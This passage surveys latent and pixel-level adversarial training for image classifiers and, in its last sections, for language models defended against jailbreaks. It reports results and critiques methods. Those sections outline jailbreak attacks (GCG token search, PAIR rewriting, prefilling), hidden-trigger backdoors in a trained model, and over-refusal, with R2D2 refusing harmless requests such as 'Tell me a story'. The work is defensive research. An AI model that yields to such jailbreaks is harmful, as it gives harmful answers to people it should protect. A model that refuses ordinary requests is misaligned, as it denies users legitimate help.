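Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned with both hidden-layer and pixel attacks for one to five epochs. The best setting, ω = 0.2, gave the hidden-layer attack four times the weight of the pixel attack. They compared this fine-tuning with the same amount of further PGD training and with adding random noise to the hidden layer, a control that Park and Lee's experiments lack. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broader ones.

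| Dataset | Robust, more PGD training | Robust, hidden noise | Robust, LAT | Clean, more PGD training | Clean, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.2% | 46.4% | 53.0% | 87.3% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.2% | 21.9% | 26.4% | 60.4% | 60.9% |
| SVHN | 53.5% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.0% | 17.3% | 20.1% | 91.8% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | 92.9% | 92.2% | 93.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

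Robust accuracy is measured under 100-step PGD. LAT raises it by 4 to 7 points on every dataset except MNIST, while random noise barely raises it, so the direction of the perturbation matters here.

The table shows results for the layers that worked best, which could overstate the method's benefit, but picking one of four layers at random in each training step gave almost the same result on CIFAR-10. The network also did better against transfer and query-based attacks, which makes it less likely that gradient masking explains the whole gain. But 100-step PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, which did not exist yet, so the true gain may be smaller.

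LAT adds computation to PGD training. If both attacks take seven steps and the hidden layer is halfway up the network, each batch takes 27 units of computation by the finer count, compared with 17 for PGD training. The two epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 therefore take as much computation as about three epochs of PGD training. This is a modest amount for a gain of 7 points, but it comes on top of a full PGD run. Kumari and colleagues also tried a single FGSM step in the hidden layer instead of the multi-step attack. It gave only 48.8% robust accuracy, compared with about 54% for full LAT under the same kind of test, so removing the extra steps removed most of the benefit.

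On CIFAR-10, Kumari and colleagues found that LAT's robustness improved as they attacked deeper layers, and declined only near the end of the network. This need not contradict the SLAT experiment. SLAT relies on hidden perturbations to stop a single-step method from collapsing. In LAT, a multi-step pixel attack already prevents collapse, so the hidden attack can target the remaining weaknesses.

### LAFEAT and attacks that use hidden features

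Hidden layers can also help the attacker. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu use them to find a perturbation that they apply to the pixels, within the usual budget. Every successful attack therefore produces a real adversarial example, which a successful perturbation of the activations may not.

The attack freezes the target network and trains a small classifier on the output of each of its blocks. It then runs a version of PGD against the target's own output and one of these classifiers at the same time. It divides each set of logits by its margin before combining them, so that neither dominates because of its scale. When the small classifier is already wrong, the attack uses only the target's output. The second-to-last block was usually the most useful.

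Yu and colleagues tested 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. LAFEAT reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack in all 24 cases. One version did this with at most 6,000 forward passes per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack. The table shows some CIFAR-10 results for the strongest version, which takes up to 100,000 passes.

| Defence | Accuracy claimed | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
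| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| YOPO | 47.98% | 44.83% | 44.71% |
| Fast training | 46.44% | 43.41% | 43.27% |
| Feature scattering | 60.60% | 36.64% | 35.94% |
| Stylized adversarial defense | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% |
| Manifold regularization | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |

For TRADES, YOPO and Fast training, using hidden features in the attack lowers robust accuracy by only 0.12 to 0.14 points more than AutoAttack does. The difference is larger for defences whose claimed robustness was mostly false, but AutoAttack had already shown that those were weak. Yu and colleagues argue that evaluations should no longer treat a network as a single function from pixels to output. Their results support using LAFEAT as an extra check, but they don't show that AutoAttack badly overestimates the robustness of ordinary adversarially trained models.

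The 24 defences do not include SLAT, LAT, layerwise training with stored gradients or Qian and colleagues' logit method. LAFEAT would be a natural test for all four. SLAT already has an AutoAttack result of 44.6%, which LAFEAT would lower only slightly if SLAT behaves like Fast training and YOPO. The stored-gradient and logit methods first need an ordinary white-box PGD test.

Yu and colleagues also tried to strengthen the hidden layers through training. They trained two networks with seven-step PGD. In one, small classifiers attached to the blocks also had to classify the perturbed images correctly. With these classifiers, accuracy rose from 41.05% to 41.26% under LAFEAT and from 47.06% to 47.17% under 100-step PGD. These differences are well within the sampling error for 10,000 test images, though Yu and colleagues conclude that robust hidden features make the whole network more robust.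 Clean accuracy rose more, from 79.6% to 83.5%.

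## The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without adversarial training. The ordinary network classified 93.8% of unaltered test images correctly, but none under a 10-step PGD attack. The PGD-trained network classified 83.5% correctly without the attack and 43.5% under it. Several latent methods aim to reduce this ten-point loss of clean accuracy, but how far any method can reduce it depends on whether the loss comes from the images themselves, the training data or the kind of classifier.

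### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one reliable feature $x_1$ and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

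With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when noise shifts it more than three standard deviations away from the label's sign. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training relies on the weak features.

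An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by $2\eta$ against the label. For a positive example, this shifts the expected value of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the accuracy of the classifier that uses the average falls to 0.1%. The same budget can't change the sign of $x_1$, so the classifier that uses only $x_1$ still scores 95%.

Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

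$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

when the budget is $2\eta$ or more. With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which $x_1$ and the weak features disagree. For example, $x_1$ is −1 but the weak features look positive in 5% of clean positive inputs, because $x_1$ is wrong, and in 95% of negative inputs after the attack. A classifier can't tell these two groups apart, so it can get the attacked inputs right only by getting the clean ones wrong. Each point of clean accuracy it gives up gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

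More training data wouldn't help, since the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the exact probabilities. In experiments on real images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy with few training images, most clearly on MNIST. With more images this benefit shrank, and on the full datasets adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. If a shortage of data were the only cause of the loss, one would expect the loss to shrink as images were added.

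*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that attacks on the more accurate ones tended to succeed with smaller perturbations. For example, a model that responds to small differences between dog breeds is more accurate, but an attacker can exploit the same sensitivity.

### How TRADES divides the error

An image counts towards the robust error if the network misclassifies it or any other image within the budget around it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide these images into two groups. Either the network already misclassifies the unaltered image, or it classifies that image correctly but a decision boundary lies within the budget. No image can be in both groups, so

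$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

where $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the natural error and $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the boundary error. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%. Most of its failures under attack are therefore on images that it classifies correctly when nobody alters them.

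Reducing either natural or boundary error can increase the other. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches from each interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that follows the labels has no natural error, but every input is within ε of an interval with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%. However, the attacker in this example can change an input's correct label by moving it. Attack budgets for images are meant to prevent this, so we can infer little about photographs from the example.

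Both errors count mistakes, which gives training no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, replaces them with smooth losses:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \Big]$$

The first loss compares the network's output with the label, and the second compares its outputs on the clean and perturbed images. For each batch, the program adds a little random noise to the images, because the second loss has zero gradient at the clean image. It then takes several PGD steps to maximise the second loss, and updates the weights using both losses. The second loss doesn't involve the label, so training can also use unlabelled images. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that a sum of this kind is an upper bound on the robust error. The extension to more classes is heuristic.

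The weight β (which the paper writes as 1/λ) controls how much clean accuracy the network gives up for robustness. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β grows, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1.0 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, so the trade-off is much milder on an easy task.

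### Whether the images force a trade-off

Yang and colleagues argue that image datasets do not make a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy unavoidable, because images of different classes are far apart compared with the usual perturbation budgets. They measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training images | Budget |
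|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every dataset, the smallest distance between images of different classes is more than twice the budget, so the regions an attacker can reach from any two such images do not overlap.

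They then prove that such a separation allows a classifier to be both perfectly accurate and robust. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, let $f_i(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by $r$, and choose the class with the smallest value. An unaltered image has a value of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A perturbation smaller than $r$ changes each value by less than 1, so the correct class still has the smallest value. On CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

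Building this classifier requires knowing every possible image of each class. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which does badly on raw CIFAR-10 pixels. The theorem therefore proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists if the classes are separated, but gives no practical way to find one.

Yang and colleagues also argue that the task of Tsipras and colleagues is unrealistic because its classes overlap. But a sample from that task would look well separated too. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, the closest two examples with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the attacker's budget of 0.06, because at least one of so many random features nearly always differs a lot. Yet no classifier can be both accurate and robust on that task, so wide separation in a sample doesn't show that such a classifier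 exists. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee separation beyond the images they tested.

On CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained network correctly classified 99.8% of the clean training images and 93.5% of them under attack, compared with 83.5% and 43.5% for the test images. The network therefore had enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, but much of this performance didn't carry over to new images. TRADES networks had a similar gap between training and test performance.

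Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 by 3.7 points and hardly changed clean accuracy. For plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but didn't improve robustness. All these tests used a fairly weak 10-step attack, but they suggest that at least part of the trade-off comes from how networks learn from limited data.

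### How far a robust boundary has to move

The choice of model can also cause a trade-off. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes earlier work by Nakkiran on a task where linear classifiers can't be both robust and accurate. Nakkiran attributed this to the classifiers being too simple. Morris and colleagues ask what happens when the classifier can have any shape.

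They compare two decision boundaries for a task with two classes. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable class at every point, which gives it the highest possible clean accuracy. The robust classifier minimises the error under the worst perturbations of size ε. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two boundaries is at most

$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ if the Bayes boundary may have corners,} \qquad C\varepsilon \;\text{ if it is smooth}$$

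where $C$ depends on the task but not on ε.

Both rates come from balancing two effects on robust error. As the boundary moves away from the Bayes boundary, clean error increases at a rate roughly proportional to the distance $D$ between them, because one class becomes clearly more probable. But robust error also counts correctly classified points within ε of the boundary, and cutting off a bend leaves fewer of these points because it shortens the boundary. If the bend has radius $r$, this reduction is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon/r$. On a smooth boundary $r$ is fixed, so the two effects balance when $D$ is proportional to ε. At a corner the new boundary can bend with a radius of about $D$, so the reduction is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon/D$ and the effects balance when $D^2$ is proportional to ε.

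The best earlier bound was proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072, so this factor is 0.999 at the usual budget of 8/255, and the bound barely shrinks with the budget. The new exponents don't depend on $d$, but in the smooth case the constant typically grows in proportion to it. Multiplying $d$ by 8/255 gives about 96, while the L-infinity distance between two images can't exceed 1. The new bound for the smooth case is therefore uninformative for CIFAR-10 at this budget unless the rest of the constant is below about 0.01.

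Even the milder condition of the finite-data version requires roughly $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples, which is about $10^{6900}$ for CIFAR-10 and impossible to collect. The bounds also cover only two classes, and they describe the best possible classifier of any form rather than a neural network trained with PGD. They limit how far the decision boundary moves but don't directly give the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

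The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a limit on linear classifiers. The two results are still compatible. The reliable feature in the earlier task takes only two values, which violates the smoothness conditions for the new bounds, and the attacker's budget in that task is large compared with the weak features' signal.

### Judging a claimed improvement

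A method improves the trade-off if it raises robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy, or the reverse, under the same budget and attack. Zhang and colleagues' larger TRADES network meets this standard with β = 1, scoring 88.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 49.1% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network of the same design. With β = 6 it scored 84.9% and 56.6%, which alone doesn't show whether the method is better or only trades clean accuracy for robustness.

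Comparing whole curves solves this problem. Suppose a new method scores 86% on clean images and 47% under attack, in the same setting as the table of β values above. A straight line between the TRADES results for β = 1 and β = 2 gives about 46.7% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, so the new method gains only 0.3 points of robust accuracy, about as much as the variation between training runs. Comparing it only with the TRADES network with β = 5 would instead suggest a gain of 4.3 points of clean accuracy for a modest loss of robustness.

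High clean accuracy alone is easy to get, since a network that training has barely changed will keep it. Zhang and colleagues tested two older regularisation methods on CIFAR-10, adding random noise to the images and penalising gradients. The networks scored 94.6% and 95.3% respectively on clean images, about the same as an ordinary network, but only 0.15% and 0% under PGD attack. The logit method's smaller loss of clean accuracy may have the same explanation, since nobody has published a white-box test of the method. On CIFAR-10, SLAT has slightly higher clean accuracy than PGD training but is less robust under AutoAttack.

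The network, data and training schedule should match too, as they do in the FastAT Benchmark. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) also standardises the data augmentation and averages its results over four kinds of it. However, one of its main plots hides the trade-off by averaging clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy. A network with 90% clean accuracy and 40% AutoAttack accuracy has the same average, 65%, as one with 75% and 55%.

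Their benchmark also shows that several training methods raised robust accuracy but made the network's confidence a worse guide to its errors, a problem that the trade-off curve doesn't show. This matters for a system that is supposed to decline to answer when it is unsure, because it will still give wrong answers when it is confident in them.

### LADDER

Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2022), in *LADDER*, blame the loss of clean accuracy partly on the perturbed images themselves. They argue that pixel attacks produce noisy, repetitive images that push the decision boundary too far. Their method alters a classifier's features instead and turns the result back into an image:

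1. It takes an ordinarily trained classifier and records the features $z$ that enter the last layer.
2. It fits a linear support vector machine to the features of 400 images to separate two classes. A small extra layer learns weights $a$ for the individual features. The normal $n$ is the direction perpendicular to the fitted boundary.
3. It moves an image's features along this direction by a step $s$:

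$$z' = z + s\,(a \odot n)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors value by value.

4. A generator, which has learned to reconstruct images from their features, turns $z'$ into an image.
5. The program retrains the classifier on the original and generated images, usually giving the two losses equal weight. Each generated image keeps the label of the original.

Keeping the label is risky because a long enough step turns a picture of a 2 into a picture of a 3. Zhou and colleagues describe some of their examples as ambiguous even to people. They see such images as useful for learning near the boundary, but some of the labels may be wrong. The method also doesn't keep the image within a pixel budget. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Transfer Attack* that clipping a generator's code does not correspond in any principled way to an L-infinity limit on the pixels.

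The CIFAR-10 tests used ResNet-18 and transferred perturbations. The table shows accuracies in per cent. CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen class. LADDER-GAN is a variant with a stronger generator. Zhou and colleagues left out results where training and testing used the same attack.

| Training | Clean | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
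| Ordinary | 88.99 | 56.87 | 59.99 | 42.31 |
| PGD examples | 79.12 | – | 72.15 | 69.37 |
| CW examples | 84.53 | 79.46 | – | 77.55 |
| LADDER | 85.92 | 60.18 | 53.92 | 47.75 |
| LADDER-GAN | 85.04 | 58.83 | 60.39 | 45.68 |
| TRADES | 74.32 | 73.89 | 73.01 | 73.79 |
| TRADES with LADDER | 80.70 | 77.04 | 76.20 | 76.78 |

The AutoAttack column isn't comparable with the usual white-box results, in which an ordinary network scores close to zero. Even in this easier test, LADDER did poorly. Compared with ordinary training, it lost 3.1 points of clean accuracy and 6.1 points under CW, and gained 3.3 points under PGD and 5.4 under AutoAttack. Training on CW examples gave almost the same clean accuracy as LADDER and 30 points more under AutoAttack. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LADDER was weaker than some pixel methods on CIFAR-10 and attribute this to the difficulty of generating such images.

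Adding LADDER to TRADES improved the results in every column. This looks more promising, but LADDER may have made up for a poor training setup, because the TRADES baseline was weak. Its clean accuracy of 74.3% is lower than Zhang and colleagues got with the same type of network at any value of β they tried.

Zhou and colleagues ran white-box tests with standard attacks only on MNIST. LADDER's accuracy under FGSM was 19.6%, compared with 81.0% for a network trained on PGD examples. Its accuracy under PGD was 9.0%, compared with 76.3% for a network trained on FGSM examples. LADDER still came first in their summary, which averages each method's rank across the attacks. It did well under several weaker attacks, and the ranking ignores the size of the differences between methods.

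The direction of the perturbation may not matter much either. On SVHN, perturbing along the normal gave better results than perturbing in a random direction. On MNIST, the two had the same average rank, and the random direction did better against transferred PGD examples (56.9% compared with 49.2%). Zhou and colleagues don't report this comparison for CIFAR-10.

The support vector machine adds little computation, but the generator may add a lot. On MNIST, the generator trained for 1,000 epochs, while the classifier's retraining took 100. After the generator is trained, each new example needs only one forward pass through it, with no attack steps. LADDER could therefore take less time than multi-step PGD training if many classifiers shared one generator, but each classifier would normally need its own because the generator learns from one classifier's features. Zhou and colleagues give no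 training times and suggest removing the generator in future work.

### On-manifold and dual manifold training

Another approach searches a generator's code for the worst perturbation. If natural images lie near a smooth manifold, a good generator produces only images on or near it. On-manifold training looks for a small change ζ to the code $z$ that raises the classifier's loss on the generated image:

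$$\max_{\lVert \zeta \rVert \le \rho} \; L\big(f(h(z+\zeta)),\, y\big)$$

where $h$ is the generator, $f$ is the classifier and ρ is a budget for the code. The classifier then trains on the resulting image with its original label.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) compared the on-manifold attack with ordinary pixel attacks. They knew the exact manifold for one dataset of artificial images of letters. For real images, such as photographs of clothing, they had to approximate it with a trained generator. They found that pixel attacks usually move an image off the manifold, while the on-manifold attack finds realistic images that the classifier misclassifies.

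Adversarial images that stay on the data manifold are much like ordinary test errors, and training on them improved accuracy on unaltered test images. It didn't protect against pixel attacks, because the classifier was never trained on perturbations that leave the manifold. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness to pixel changes and accuracy on new images are separate goals that don't have to conflict. Their results support the claim that the goals are separate more directly than the claim that they are compatible, since improving one without affecting the other doesn't show how to achieve both.

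Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, extended the idea to larger photographs. They replaced each ImageNet photograph with the closest image a StyleGAN generator could produce, so that every image had an exact latent code. On-manifold training again improved clean accuracy and robustness to on-manifold attacks, but pixel attacks still broke the network.

Dual manifold adversarial training attacks both the latent code and the pixels, and trains on both kinds of image. It was about as robust to pixel attacks as standard adversarial training and had higher clean accuracy, so it seems to improve the trade-off. It also resisted some changes that neither attack had used during training, such as colour shifts, and showed similar gains on natural photographs outside the generator's range. It is a fairer test of latent attacks than LADDER because it keeps the pixel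 attack, so the comparison with standard training shows what the latent attack adds.

The method is slower than PGD training because each attack step on the latent code runs through both the generator and the classifier, and the pixel attack adds further computation. The method also needs a generator that covers the images well, which is easier to get when the dataset consists of the generator's own output.

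On-manifold attacks may also matter in practice. Shaar and colleagues search the latent space of Stable Diffusion's image encoder for perturbations that transfer between classifiers. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 fooled nine ImageNet networks, including ResNet-50 itself, 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best rival attack. They enforce their 16/255 pixel budget only through a penalty, so some images may exceed it, which makes the comparison less certain.

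### Leading models and generated training data

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% AutoAttack accuracy. Its natural error is 6.3% and its boundary error is at least 20.0%, each about half the corresponding error of Mądry and colleagues' network or less. Its clean accuracy matches that of Yang and colleagues' ordinary network. Large networks trained only for clean accuracy now exceed 97%, so some of the loss remains, but most of the ten-point loss from 2020 was avoidable.

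Much of the improvement came from generated training images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) trained classifiers on up to 50 million images from a diffusion model, which creates pictures by gradually removing noise. The largest network reached 93.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 70.7% under AutoAttack. The diffusion model was trained on the same 50,000 photographs, so it added no outside data, but it gave the classifier many more images around which to become robust. This helps with the gap between training and test images that Yang and colleagues measured. In 2026, Sournac and colleagues still list synthetic data among the main ways to improve robustness.

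Unlike in LADDER and on-manifold training, the generator here only supplies additional images, and the attack still perturbs their pixels. The generated data reduces the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, but training still requires the computation for the attack.

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) reported a higher AutoAttack accuracy of 75.3% on CIFAR-10 by adding operations that suppress small variations in the hidden features of an already robust network. Such operations can also mask gradients, so the result needs to hold up against attacks designed for this defence before it counts as a clear improvement.

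Attacks on ImageNet models are usually limited to perturbations of 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) reached 78.9% accuracy on clean images and 59.6% under AutoAttack with a Swin-L transformer. With ordinary training, Swin-L reaches about 86% on clean images, so the robust model was about seven points less accurate, even with the smaller limit. *MeanSparse* reported 62.1% under AutoAttack. These records date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may have passed them.

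## Latent perturbations in the training of language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its layers then compute a list of hidden activations for each token. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. Adversarial training can make jailbreaks harder, but the attack takes an even larger share of the computation than for images.

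### Why searching for a prompt is slow

In an image, PGD can raise a colour value slightly if the gradient points that way. With text, an attacker can only swap one token for another, and the gradient at the embedding is a rough guide to which swap will help. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used attack on text, uses the gradient to pick candidate swaps, runs the model on many of them and keeps the best. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) reports that GCG takes 20 minutes on an A100 to build one adversarial prompt for a model with 7 billion weights.

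*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for five rounds of GCG. Ten PGD steps on the embeddings take 10 forward and 10 backward passes, so GCG needs about 128 times as many passes per example. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) assumes a less computationally demanding version of GCG, with 128 candidates per round, but still counts each round as 131 forward passes, excluding the computation needed to generate and judge an answer. A PGD step takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

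In 7-step PGD training on images, the attack accounts for 87.5% of the pairs of forward and backward passes. If a language model were trained on a fresh five-round GCG attack for every example, the attack would account for more than 99% of the passes.

### The training loop

Latent adversarial training avoids the search by adding a perturbation δ directly to the hidden activations at one or more chosen layers. Continuous adversarial training does the same to the embeddings. For each harmful request $x$, the training data contain an unwanted answer $\tilde y$ and a safe answer $y$, usually a refusal. The program uses PGD to find the perturbation that makes the unwanted answer most likely:

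$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \; \log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x, \delta)$$

It then updates the weights with the perturbation in place:

$$\min_\theta \; \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y \mid x, \delta^*)}_{\text{toward}} \; + \; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x, \delta^*)}_{\text{away}} \; \underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(v \mid u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

The first term makes the safe answer more likely and the second makes the unwanted answer less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary requests $u$ with good answers $v$, because without this term a model can reduce its loss by refusing everything. The second term can fall without limit as the unwanted answer's probability approaches zero, so Xhonneux and colleagues almost stop optimising the first two terms once those terms pass a cut-off.

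This attack is targeted. Most image work uses untargeted attacks, which here would make the good answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, found that untargeted training made models about as robust as targeted training did to some jailbreaks, but much less robust to others.

A recipe in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with an L2 budget of 6. It takes 16 PGD steps, then four gradient steps on the weights, and trains for 500 steps in total. Each attack step runs through the whole network because the perturbation starts at the embeddings, so perturbing hidden layers saves little computation here. The large saving comes from replacing the search over discrete tokens with PGD.

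### The first experiments, in 2024

The main 2024 experiments used models of up to 8 billion weights that are now several generations old, so their figures are mostly of historical interest. The baseline for training compute was R2D2, the discrete-search method in *HarmBench*. Mazeika and colleagues carried attacks over from one batch to the next, an idea from Free training. They kept a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and improved eight of them with five rounds of GCG before each weight update. Even so, 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request.

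Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used untargeted attacks to protect models against failures their developers had not anticipated. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of good and harmful text with eight hidden triggers, then fine-tuned it on good text while perturbing layer 4 of 32. On one of two datasets, this made the model forget harmful text with less damage to its predictions on good text than perturbing the embeddings did. On the other, the two methods performed about equally. Which method removed the triggers better depended on the dataset, and some settings of both methods strengthened the triggers. Casper and colleagues measured the model's loss on these texts and did not test jailbreaks.

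Xhonneux and colleagues tested jailbreaks on five models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Their first method, CAT, uses the loss above with embedding perturbations. The second, CAPO, compares the model with its original version and needs no separate data on ordinary requests. Both methods made the models more resistant to GCG and usually to the other attacks. None of the attacks in the main comparison succeeded against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO, but the test used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate could still be about 7%.

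Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four hidden layers as well as the embeddings. These are their results for Llama3-8B-instruct, with attack success rates in the first four rows. Refusal training uses the same kind of loss without perturbation. Prefilling attacks supply the beginning of the model's answer, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| | Original model | Refusal training | With latent attacks |
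|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Relative training compute | – | 1 | 9 |

Refusal training alone achieved most of the improvement under every attack except PAIR, where it made the model more vulnerable. Adding latent attacks reduced all four success rates further, but required nine times as much compute and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand.

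### How much cheaper than discrete search

Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 requires 299 times as many total passes as CAPO, and their figures give a ratio of 708 for CAT. They assume 2,000 weight updates for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500. With 500 updates and the other assumptions unchanged, the ratios would be about 75 and 177.

The difference in running time is also smaller than the difference in pass counts. Sheshadri and colleagues' method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. Nearly all of GCG's passes are forward passes, which take less computation than backward passes through the weights. A GPU can also evaluate many GCG candidates at once, while PGD steps must run one after another. A 36-fold reduction is still much larger than anything possible on CIFAR-10, where removing a 10-step attack reduces computation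 by at most a factor of 11.

A single attack step would save more compute. Xhonneux and colleagues tried one with CAPO and found comparable robustness but slightly lower usefulness. They do not report the collapse that single-step training causes in image classifiers.

### Stronger tests and excessive refusals

A model that refuses too many requests can look both safe and capable. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered a polite version of the same request. The harmful training requests were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. Standard knowledge tests missed this because they usually leave out the chat formatting that triggers the refusals.

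*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods under a wider set of attacks. Its own method, also called MixAT, uses a language model to rephrase some of the harmful requests persuasively and then perturbs the embeddings of the result, so the continuous attack starts from text that is already adversarial. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. "Any attack" is the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded, and XSTest contains harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

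| Training | Harmless commands answered | XSTest answered | GCG success | PAIR success | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 30.0% | 33.6% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| CAT, released model | 97.5% | 50.8% | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
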